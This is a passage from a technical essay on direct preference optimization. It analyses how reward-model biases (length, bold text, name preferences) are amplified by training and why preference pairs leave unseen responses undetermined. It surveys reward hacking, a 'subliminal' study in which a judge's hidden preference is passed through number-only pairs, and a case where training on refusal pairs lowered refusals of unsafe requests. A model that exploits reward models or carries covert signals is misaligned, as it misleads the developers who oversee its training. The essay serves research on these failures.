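| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The reward model favored lists and bold text about equally, but offline DPO produced 62% of the increase in lists that iterative DPO did, and 14% of the increase in bold text.

The formats' different starting rates can explain this. Lists appeared in 27% of responses, so about 79% of prompts would have at least one list among the five samples. Bold text appeared in 0.37% of responses, so only 1.8% of prompts, or about 1,100 of the 60,000, would have a bold response. Both figures assume that the formats are spread evenly over the prompts. Those shares are fixed in offline DPO, where tripling the number of pairs from the original model had added almost nothing. After the first batch of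 iterative DPO, the policy used bold text in 4.2% of responses, about as often as the offline policy did at the end. At that rate, 19% of the prompts in the next batch would have at least one bold response, a tenfold increase in the share of pairs that could pass on the bias.

Iterative DPO also reset its reference policy after every batch, and PPO used a weaker KL penalty, so both could drift further from the starting model than offline DPO could. These differences may well have raised the online figures for both features, but they don't obviously explain why offline DPO nearly matched PPO on lists and fell far behind on bold text.

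Offline DPO also increased the use of bold text when the starting model already used it often. Zhang and colleagues repeated the offline runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which used bold text in roughly 43% of its answers. Training increased the use of both bold text and lists with all four reward models they tried, including the one whose training data contained neither.

### From leaning labels to a leaning policy

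A policy can become more biased than the labels it learned from. Ferrara and colleagues introduced a bias by ending every response with a signature and simulating 60 annotators who, on average, favored names usually given to women by about 1 in log-odds. Between otherwise equal responses, that means choosing the favored name 73% of the time. DPO raised the share of responses signed with such names from 50% to 96% for a policy built on a half-billion-parameter model, and from 47% to 97% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

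The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains this. A bias of $b$ multiplies the odds of the favored feature by $e^{b/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $b=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Training raised the smaller model's odds only 27-fold, far short of the optimum, but that still turned a moderate bias into near-universal use of the feature.

Results with real annotators were less uniform. Equal biases in their labels can have quite unequal effects on what a policy writes. In MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people, longer responses beat shorter ones about 73% of the time, and responses with Markdown formatting beat those without it at about the same rate. DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens, but raised the share of answers with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. The implicit reward had still learned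 the Markdown bias, since it predicted held-out labels 6.6 percentage points more accurately on pairs that differed in Markdown than on pairs that did not.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured what bias passes from a reward model's labels to a model trained on them. They took five existing responses from Gemma-2-9B to each of 60,000 prompts, had a reward model choose the best and the worst, and trained Gemma on the pairs with DPO. They did this with three reward models and with versions of the two smaller ones that subtracted a length penalty.

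| Reward model | Pairs won by the longer response | Length after DPO, in characters | Pairs won by the response with more bold text | Bold markers after DPO | Paragraph breaks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 1,323 | – | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| GRM, 2B | 55% | 1,538 | 65% | 21.2 | 8.6 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 63% | 1,612 | 67% | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| INF, 70B | 51% | 1,669 | 67% | 19.8 | 8.1 |
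| GRM with length penalty | 26% | 1,194 | 55% | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 41% | 1,346 | 59% | 15.3 | 6.7 |

The percentages exclude pairs where the two responses tied on the feature. All three unmodified reward models increased length, bold text and paragraph breaks, although FsfairX hardly increased paragraph breaks.

The penalty rows are the best evidence that the judge's preferences caused the changes. The candidate responses were the same with and without the penalty, so only the reward model's choices among them differed. With GRM, penalizing length made the answers shorter than before DPO. It also raised exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66, which may be another case of the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

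How often a reward model favors the longer response is not enough to predict how much longer the policy's answers will become. The largest reward model favored the longer response in only 51% of pairs, yet the policy trained on its choices wrote the longest answers of all. Either the difference in length was larger in the pairs where it favored the longer response, or length was correlated with something else that it scored highly.

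Shinoda and colleagues designed their own correction to act on several biases at once. They found the neurons in the reward model whose activity best tracked each unwanted feature and held them at their median values. These neurons made up less than 2% of the total. With GRM, this brought paragraph breaks back to 7.9 but reduced bold markers only from 21.2 to 20.1.

### Errors that the judge did not make

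Training on the pairs can also introduce fitting errors, which the judge never made.

Such mistakes can come from correlations in the data. If the correct answers tend to be longer, DPO can learn to reward length even when the judge cares only about correctness. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem persists even with unlimited data. The correlation comes from the source of the pairs, so more pairs from that source will show the same correlation.

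The choice of models that write the responses can matter as much as the choice of judge. If a single strong model writes all the winners and a single weak one all the losers, any habit of the strong model predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared data made this way with data from a larger pool of models and a separate judge. The implicit reward's accuracy differed by about 27% between the two, which suggests that DPO learned signals other than the intended preference.

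Moya and colleagues countered such correlations by adding ties to the data. In a tie, the two responses are equally good but differ in the unwanted feature, and each wins half the time. A tie has no effect if the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward. They therefore chose the ties with the largest gap in implicit reward, and needed fewer than with random selection to get a similar reduction.

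Chance is another source of mistakes. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a judge with no bias at all, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. Such a judge still prefers the worse response some of the time, and if a kind of response appears only once or twice in the data, a single unlucky label can decide how training treats it. They distinguish two results:

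- In Type I reward hacking, a poor response wins by chance and training makes it much more likely.
- In Type II reward hacking, a good response loses by chance and training makes a starting model that already favored it worse.

The Type I example has three responses. The data cover a good response, A, very well but include a bad response, C, only once, in a comparison with A. If A's reward is 1 higher than C's, C still wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, DPO can always reduce its loss by raising C's probability, and no other pair in the data counteracts this. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because it affects only how strongly the loss favors raising C's probability.

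Rashidinejad and Tian prove that for any $\beta$ and any dataset of at least two pairs, there are problems of this kind in which DPO has at least about a 10% chance of losing over 0.15 in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Type II, the corresponding loss is over 0.1. In the proofs, each response has its own adjustable parameter. In a language model the responses share parameters, so evidence from similar pairs could outweigh one unlucky label. The theorems show that DPO has no general protection against chance, but they don't show how often this harms real models.

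Their remedy has one part for each type. Against Type I, POWER trains the policy to do well even under the least favorable rewards that still fit the labels. In practice, this adds a loss term that makes chosen responses more likely. In the example, A is the chosen response far more often than C, so the extra term keeps the policy favoring A. POWER alone does not prevent Type II.

To counter Type II, they let the labels change during training. For a single comparison that $y_1$ won, the update is proportional to $l-\sigma(d)$, where $l$ is the label and $d$ is the policy's current preference for $y_1$ over its rival. An ordinary label stays at 1, so the update never quite reaches zero. A dynamic label starts at 1 and moves toward $\sigma(d)$, and the updates stop when the two meet. The label moves at a set speed, while $d$ moves faster the more often the comparison appears in the data. If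 the comparison is rare, the label reaches $\sigma(d)$ before $d$ has changed much, so the policy stays close to where it began. If it is common, the policy learns the preference before the label has moved far.

With Llama-3-8B, the combined method scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard. The gains were larger when other models had written the pairs, as one would expect if poor coverage were the problem. But the combined method also changes how the loss treats length, and nearly every pair in a language-model dataset occurs only once, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from resisting unlucky labels.

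### When the judge also picks the responses

The claim assumes that the judge had no part in choosing which responses to compare, but in many datasets it did. In both formatting studies, a reward model scored five responses to each prompt, and only the highest and lowest scoring became a pair. The dataset is fixed during training, but the reward model's scores were already used to search among responses when the pairs were made.

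Suppose the developers with 10,000 prompts sample 200 responses to each instead of two. At the same rate of 19 in 174,760, about 217 of the two million responses would be flawed. If the judge gave each of these the top score for its prompt, flawed responses would win about 215 pairs, or 2.2% of the data. That is three times the share of matched pairs that made Zhang and colleagues' reward model strongly favor bold text. With five samples per prompt, flawed responses would win about five pairs.

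This is a serious objection to the usual wording of the claim. Answering it requires counting every score the judge gave while developers were building the dataset, including scores for responses they threw away. The search is still limited because, as in best-of-n sampling, choosing among $n$ responses can make a pattern at most $n$ times as common. That limit no longer applies if the responses came from a policy that an earlier online run had trained against the same judge. The pairs could then contain exploits that took hundreds of adaptive updates to develop, and developers could not tell this from the DPO run.

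Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the effect of stronger selection. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, used ArmoRM to choose the best and worst, and trained four models with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 scores did not improve steadily with more samples, and often declined.

Further experiments by Xiao and colleagues point to the losers as the problem, rather than winners that the reward model overrated. When they chose a loser about two standard deviations below the average score instead of the worst response, higher-scoring winners gave better results. Performance improved with $n$, at least up to a point, when they took the best of all $n$ samples as the winner and the worst of only five as the loser. Pairing the best of all $n$ samples with the worst of all $n$ also gave the lowest training loss, which they see as a possible sign of overfitting.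 But AlpacaEval's judge, a GPT-4 model, shares ArmoRM's bias toward bold text, so the benchmark could have missed some exploitation of the reward model.

The feature a judge selects for may also be invisible to a human reader. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model continued lists of numbers, five times per prompt. The judge, a second copy of the model, scored each list by how much more likely the list became when the judge was told that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. The best and worst lists became a pair. Choosing a best and a worst from five can convey up to 4.3 bits, though the paper describes the channel as one bit per comparison.

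After DPO on these pairs, the model was asked to name its favorite animal from a list of five. Its preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's, and 7.9 points lower when the winners and losers in the pairs were swapped. The pairs contained only numbers and were the only route by which the judge's bias could reach the model, yet the bias showed up in its answers about animals. The effect was much weaker for pandas, and the main experiment required access to the judge's probabilities.

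## Why the pairs leave unseen responses undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on how much training has changed the log-probability of each winner relative to its loser. Policies that assign the same probabilities to the responses in the pairs can therefore assign different probabilities to all other responses.

### One pair and three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset contains one pair, in which the judge preferred the first response to the second. Nobody has judged the third. With $\beta=1$, compare two policies:

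| | First response (winner) | Second response (loser) | Third response (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy A: probability | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Policy A: implicit reward | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Policy B: probability | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Policy B: implicit reward | −1.49 | −3.69 | 1.50 |

Both policies make the winner nine times as likely as the loser, so both have an implicit reward gap of $\log 9$, or about 2.20, and a loss of $\log(10/9)$, or about 0.105. Policy A leaves the third response as likely as it was before training. Policy B produces it 90% of the time and produces the winner less than a quarter as often as the reference did.

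Any policy of the form $(0.9m,\;0.1m,\;1-m)$ has the same loss. The third response may be the best of the three or complete nonsense. A judge with no errors could have supplied the same label, and the loss would still not determine $m$, so a bad outcome here would be a fitting error, not a judge error.

The KL penalty in the objective behind DPO doesn't rule out Policy B either. Policy B's KL divergence from the reference is 1.18, about four times Policy A's 0.29, but the DPO loss doesn't include that divergence. The derivation guarantees only that a policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and Policy B is optimal for scores of −1.49, −3.69 and 1.50. The data support the gap between the first two scores but contain no information about the third.

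### Pairs as difference vectors

Rafailov and colleagues show that the same thing happens with any realistic dataset. List the value of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every possible prompt and response in one long vector $v$. Then represent each pair by a vector $q_i$ that has +1 in the winner's position, −1 in the loser's and 0 everywhere else. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top}v\big)$$

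where $g(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ gives DPO and other choices of $g$ give IPO and SLiC. If the vectors $q_i$ form the rows of a matrix $Q$, the loss depends on the policy only through $Qv$. Adding any vector $u$ with $Qu=0$ leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors make up the null space of $Q$.

In the example, $Q$ has the single row $(1,-1,0)$. Going from Policy A to Policy B changes the log-probabilities by $(-2.08,\,-2.08,\,+1.50)$, which is in the null space because the first two changes are equal. For a language model, the null space is enormous, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens, and 10,000 pairs impose at most 10,000 constraints on their log-probabilities.

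Proposition 1 of the same paper, which adapts an earlier result by Hejna and colleagues, makes the argument precise. It has two conditions:

- the null space contains a nonzero vector that involves only responses in the data;
- every prompt has at least one possible response that is not in the data.

Under these conditions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. The proof starts from any minimizer and adds a null-space vector that lowers the probability of at least one response in the data. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities may no longer add up to one. Adjusting the probability of an unseen response brings the total back to one.

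Rafailov and colleagues consider the first condition harder to meet and illustrate it with contradictory labels, where one label prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. If the reference gives both responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too, whether their combined probability is one or close to zero. But the condition also holds without contradictory labels, because lowering the log-probability of every response in the data by the same amount doesn't change the gap in log-probability between a winner and its loser. Contradictory labels matter because they give the loss a minimum at a finite gap. With a single unopposed label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum.

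Training may not find a solution even if one exists, so Rafailov and colleagues also trained policies on a problem small enough to track every outcome. The policy makes three choices in a row, much as a language model picks tokens. Each choice has three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent neural network on three of the sequences, then trained it on one pair made from two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

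All three methods tended to move a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the data, sometimes taking it from both judged sequences. The pattern was similar at every $\beta$. One DPO run kept much of the probability on the winner, but repeated runs with the same $\beta$ distributed the probability differently. The pair was the same each time, so chance differences between runs partly determined the probabilities the policy gave to sequences outside it.

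### Whether PPO has fewer solutions

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO has more such solutions than PPO. In their Theorem 4.1, PPO's solutions are the policies that are optimal, under the KL penalty, for a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible, and DPO's solutions are the policies that minimize the DPO loss. The theorem states that DPO's solutions include all of PPO's and at least one more.

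DPO can reach all of PPO's solutions. If a policy is optimal for some reward model, its implicit reward equals that model's score, up to a constant that cancels within each pair. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is already as low as possible.

To show that DPO has extra solutions, Xu and colleagues use a counterexample with three responses and one pair:

| | Winner | Loser | Unseen response |
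|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy assigns probability $a$ to the winner and $b$ to the loser, its loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss is lowest whenever $b=0$, however small $a$ is. PPO can't reach the DPO solution in the table because PPO's optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference never gives the third response.

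The counterexample works only if the reference gives some response a probability of exactly zero. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so this never happens. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) defines its version of DPO's objective to exclude any policy that produces responses the reference can't.

The claim that DPO has extra solutions no longer holds in general when every response has a positive reference probability. In the first example, a reward model that scored the three responses at −1.49, −3.69 and 1.50 would fit the pair as well as one that scored them at 0.59, −1.61 and 0. Optimizing against the first model under the KL penalty would produce Policy B. If the reward model can assign any finite scores, PPO's solutions include all of DPO's, so any difference between the two methods must come from limits on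 the reward model or from the way training proceeds.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that DPO still does not determine a single policy. They assume that every response has a positive reference probability, that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then approaches the minimum loss if the losers' probabilities shrink to zero relative to their winners', as long as the winners keep some probability, however little.

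A lower loss therefore doesn't mean a better policy. In the first example, a policy with probabilities of 0.001, 0.000001 and about 0.999 has a loss of 0.001, roughly a hundredth of Policy A's, yet it gives the preferred response only once in a thousand attempts. Fisch and colleagues note that $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but can't prevent it. They consider their assumptions fairly realistic, because most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, while the policy may have billions of parameters.

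Xu and colleagues' simulation also covers responses with nonzero probability. They trained small networks on eight prompts, each with eight possible responses, using only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen, non-optimal response from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from favoring them.

### Why winners can become less likely

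DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, even though it trains the policy to prefer one of them. The rejected response's probability falls further. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports sharp drops for both responses on test data as well as on the training pairs. Since the policy's probabilities have to add up to one, other responses must gain the probability that these two lose.

Part of the decline can come from the choice of reference. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from the identity

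$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The right-hand side is zero when training begins and negative once the policy has changed, so the average implicit reward of the reference's own responses has to fall. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the winning responses before running DPO. The winners then resemble the reference's typical output, so their average implicit reward should fall too. In an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of winners and losers both declined when DPO followed such fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuning, the winners' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

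Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that the reference model often generates both responses in a pair, so its output resembles winners and losers combined. The identity then requires the average over both to fall, but the winners could still rise. The identity also doesn't show which responses gain.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study where the probability goes when winners become less likely, a decline they call likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the winner and catastrophic if they are much worse. To rule out complicated causes, the researchers used DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token responses.

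| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other forms of Sure |

The figures are the largest declines during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" did little harm, because the probability that "Yes" lost went to the same word with different spacing or capitalization. But training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to give the opposite answer, "Yes".

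This happens because a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector by a vector that represents the text so far. A DPO update moves the text's vector in the direction of the winner's token vector minus the loser's, which raises the score of any token whose vector points in that direction.

Suppose each token vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction $1-2=-1$. Each unit of movement lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, but of the three tokens only "Yes" gets a higher score.

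For longer responses, the model's internal representations of the two texts matter as well. Razin and colleagues measure their similarity with the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the winner and the loser. When the score is higher, the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the winner's probability is more likely to fall. In real preference datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures of similarity did not.

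The harm can be serious even if every label is right. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that raises the probability of the preferred responses.

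Fisch and colleagues calculate where the probability moves in a much simpler model, which picks each word independently and ignores word order. Suppose the winner is "the cat sat", the loser is "the dog sat" and the model's vocabulary is just these four words. Training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog", but leaves the scores of "the" and "sat" unchanged because both words appear in both responses. Once the score of "cat" has risen by 3 and that of "dog" has fallen by 3, the probability of "cat" is about 0.91. By then the winner's probability, after a slight initial rise, has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, while that of "cat cat cat" has risen from 1.6% to 75%.

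No language model is this simple, but the example shows how training can exaggerate whatever distinguishes the winner from the loser until the result resembles neither. Fisch and colleagues prove that this happens fastest when the two responses are similar.

A policy can also improve while the probabilities of the winning responses fall. In summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first rose as these probabilities fell, and declined only after they had fallen further. If the dataset contains no very good responses, a better policy has to move probability away from all of them.

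### How much the data would have to cover

Song and colleagues ask how much of the space of responses a dataset must cover before DPO is certain to work. They assume that the responses in the pairs come from the reference and define global coverage by a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy, prompt and response. The ratio has to stay bounded even for a policy that always gives the reference's rarest response. Partial coverage requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

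They prove that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a policy's implicit reward can be nearly perfect on the reference's responses while the policy does arbitrarily badly on the KL-penalized objective. Their proof again uses three responses, one of which has zero reference probability. If the policy's implicit reward is 0.1 too low on the other two, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.1/\beta}$, and the third response gets the rest. Its share is 9.5% with $\beta=1$ and 63% with $\beta=0.1$.

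This argument is stronger than Xu and colleagues' counterexample in one respect, because it doesn't rely on large errors in the learned scores. But it also requires a response that the reference never gives. If every response has a nonzero reference probability, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite and DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference's responses. This guarantee is practically useless for language models. If each token of a 200-token response has a reference probability of one half, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$.

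For online RL with a reward model, Song and colleagues prove a similar bound that needs only partial coverage. If the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in absolute value, the KL divergence of the optimized policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so coverage of more distant policies doesn't matter. Without that limit, the same counterexample would apply to online RL, because an unbounded score for the third response would shift all the probability to it. Song and colleagues consider the limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

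They also tested a direct remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is computed on fresh samples from the current policy, and these need no labels from a judge. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter model in 50.5% of comparisons after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. The KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. Both methods learned from the same verdicts, so the difference came from how they treated responses outside the pairs.

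Huang and colleagues argue that even a KL penalty is too weak when scores are learned from a fixed dataset. They find this problem even while assuming that the reference model gives every response some probability. If true rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, exponential reweighting can make a response up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely, or about 22,000 times with $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. One wrong score can therefore make a rare response dominant, even if that response appears in none of the pairs.

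They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Apart from constants, this divergence is the policy's average of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of the average of its logarithm. The largest possible increase is then about $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, or 11 in the same example. They chose this divergence because it limits how much accuracy a reward model loses when it scores the policy's responses instead of the reference's.

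The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and clips extreme differences. With $n$ pairs, Huang and colleagues prove that its shortfall in true reward against any chosen policy $\pi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$ if $\beta$ is set suitably. $C^{\pi^*}$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over that policy's own responses. The data therefore have to cover a good policy, but not every policy that training might produce. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy.

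One of their examples shows the difference. A prompt has a decent response of quality 0.5, a common bad response of quality 0 and two rare responses. One of the rare responses has quality 1 and the other 0. The learned scores can take only two forms, which agree about everything except which rare response is the good one. With ten pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Training then has no evidence for choosing between the two forms. If it picks the wrong one and $\beta=0.1$, the policies are as follows:

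| | Decent | Rare and good | Rare and bad | Common and bad | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 0.2% | 26% | 1.6% | 0.36 |

DPO makes every response in the data less likely and gives almost all the probability to a bad response that no one judged. χPO starts from the same wrong scores but still improves on the reference. A larger $\beta$ would make DPO safer here but would also limit what DPO could learn from correct scores. Huang and colleagues show, in a more elaborate example, that no value of $\beta$ solves both problems.

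The new penalty doesn't make the pairs any more informative. It does separate the two policies in the first example, giving Policy A a loss of 0.022 and Policy B a loss of 0.087. But a policy with probabilities of 0.0975, 0.0025 and 0.9 would have a slightly lower loss than Policy A, even though it gives the unseen response 90% of the time. The theorem excludes such policies by assuming a limit on how far apart a policy's implicit rewards can be. Under $\phi$, the largest factor by which a response's probability can rise grows only linearly with that limit, whereas under DPO's logarithm it would grow exponentially.

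### Which solution training finds

This may not matter in practice, because training starts from the reference, takes small steps and usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, rather than picking a minimizer at random. A language model also uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training can't change the probability of one response in isolation.

Gradient descent can't reach many of the bad solutions, as the objection says. If each response in the first example has its own adjustable score, gradient descent raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the unseen response's score unchanged. When the loss reaches 0.105, the probabilities are 0.78 for the winner, 0.09 for the loser and 0.13 for the unseen response. The unseen response has become less likely, and its probability goes to zero if training continues. Gradient descent never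 reaches Policy B, even though Policy B has the same loss.

The unseen response's probability can rise slightly if the loser was initially more common than the winner. If the winner, loser and unseen response start at probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the unseen response peaks at 0.27 and then declines. However, Song and colleagues found that DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses in a simulation with 500 unrelated responses. Plain gradient descent would not do this if each response had its own score and all the scores started equal, so the rise presumably depends on some other detail of their setup.

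Shared parameters change the outcome because they let an update about one response alter the scores of others. Song and colleagues show that this can help. In their example, two features describe each of three responses, and the features force the third response's score to equal twice the second's minus the first's. A judge who compares only the first two then settles the third as well. If the scores are 1, 5.5 and 10 and $\beta=10$, the probabilities go from one third each to 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49. Both judged responses become less likely, and the best response gains although no one judged it. (The published example has the two reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst, apparently by mistake.)

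The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features. The pairs covered only half of the responses and left out the best one, but both DPO and online RL increased its probability.

The calculation would come out the same if the third response were terrible. Suppose the three responses are 100, 200 and 300 words long, and the judge prefers the second to the first. A model that scores responses by length will favor the 300-word response even if the judge would have found it much too long. Shared parameters do select a solution, but which one depends on the features the model uses, and these may have little to do with what the judge would have preferred. The shift from "No" to "Yes" in OLMo and the shift to unseen sequences in the recurrent network both happened in models with shared parameters.

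Smaller learning rates don't address this, because the direction of the update causes the problem. In the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", even the smallest step lowers the score of "No" and raises that of "Yes". Smaller steps help only if they also reduce the total distance the policy moves.

Early stopping reduces that distance, and a policy that has barely moved can't have made a rare response common. But stopping early also limits what the policy learns from the pairs. Fisch and colleagues note that pairs with similar responses deteriorate fastest, so a stopping point early enough for them may be too early for pairs whose responses differ more. Even a single pass through the data can be too long. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and allowed them to drift relatively far from the reference, quality peaked after about a quarter of the first pass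 and then declined.

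## How DPO's implicit reward scores responses outside its data

Many policies fit the same preference pairs, and which one DPO reaches depends on the features the language model uses to generalize. Researchers can study those features by computing the implicit reward of unlabeled responses.

### Length on and off the labeled pairs

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human preferences, one of dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The labels favored longer responses only slightly. In the dialogues, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Yet the DPO-trained policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. The answers were longest at low values of $\beta$, which let the policy drift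 further from the reference model.

On the labeled responses, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On responses the policy had written, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward. Park and colleagues concluded that responses grew longer because of how the implicit reward extrapolates outside its data.

However, some of this contrast would appear even if DPO had given the policy no preference for long answers. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum, over the response's tokens, of the log ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. When the policy generates the response, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the sum tends to grow with length. Suppose DPO changed only the policy's choice of words, and the terms averaged 0.05. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy's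 answers would have an average implicit reward of 0.5 at 100 tokens and 1.0 at 200 tokens. For responses generated by the reference, the expected terms are zero or negative, so longer responses would tend to have lower implicit rewards.

The correlation between length and implicit reward also depends on how much the lengths vary. If length explains 10% of the variance in implicit reward across one set of responses, quadrupling the variance of length and changing nothing else raises that share to 31%. A policy whose responses vary more in length than the labeled ones could therefore show a stronger correlation even if each extra token had the same effect on the implicit reward.

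Park and colleagues' attempt to correct the problem fits this reading. They added $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. This gives a pair more influence on training when the winner is shorter and less when it is longer. The resulting policies' answers were much closer in length to the starting model's, but length still explained at least 30% of the variance in their implicit reward. If the correlation came only from a preference for long answers, it should have mostly disappeared once the answers became shorter.

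The doubling in length is better evidence of extrapolation than the correlation is, because it is a change in what the policy writes, and nothing in the pairs shows that people wanted answers that long. In one dialogue run, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, so repeated training on the same pairs didn't cause the increase.

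Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression on policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest models than in the two larger sizes, and it also explained more when the policy stayed closer to the reference. They hypothesize that a policy whose capacity is limited, either by few parameters or by little room to drift from the reference, extrapolates more from simple features such as length.

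The second result and Park and colleagues' finding that policies with more room to drift write longer answers can both hold, because the regression measures the share of the implicit reward that length explains, not how much longer the answers became. A policy that has changed little may have changed mainly in length, while one that has drifted further may write much longer answers but also differ from the reference in many other ways.

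DPO had problems besides length. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty to DPO, quality still fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, possibly more than it did without the penalty.

### Shared words and shared meaning

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general account of what an implicit reward learns. They compared an implicit reward model with an explicit one built from the same language model and trained on the same pairs with the same loss. The two differ only in how they turn a response into a score.

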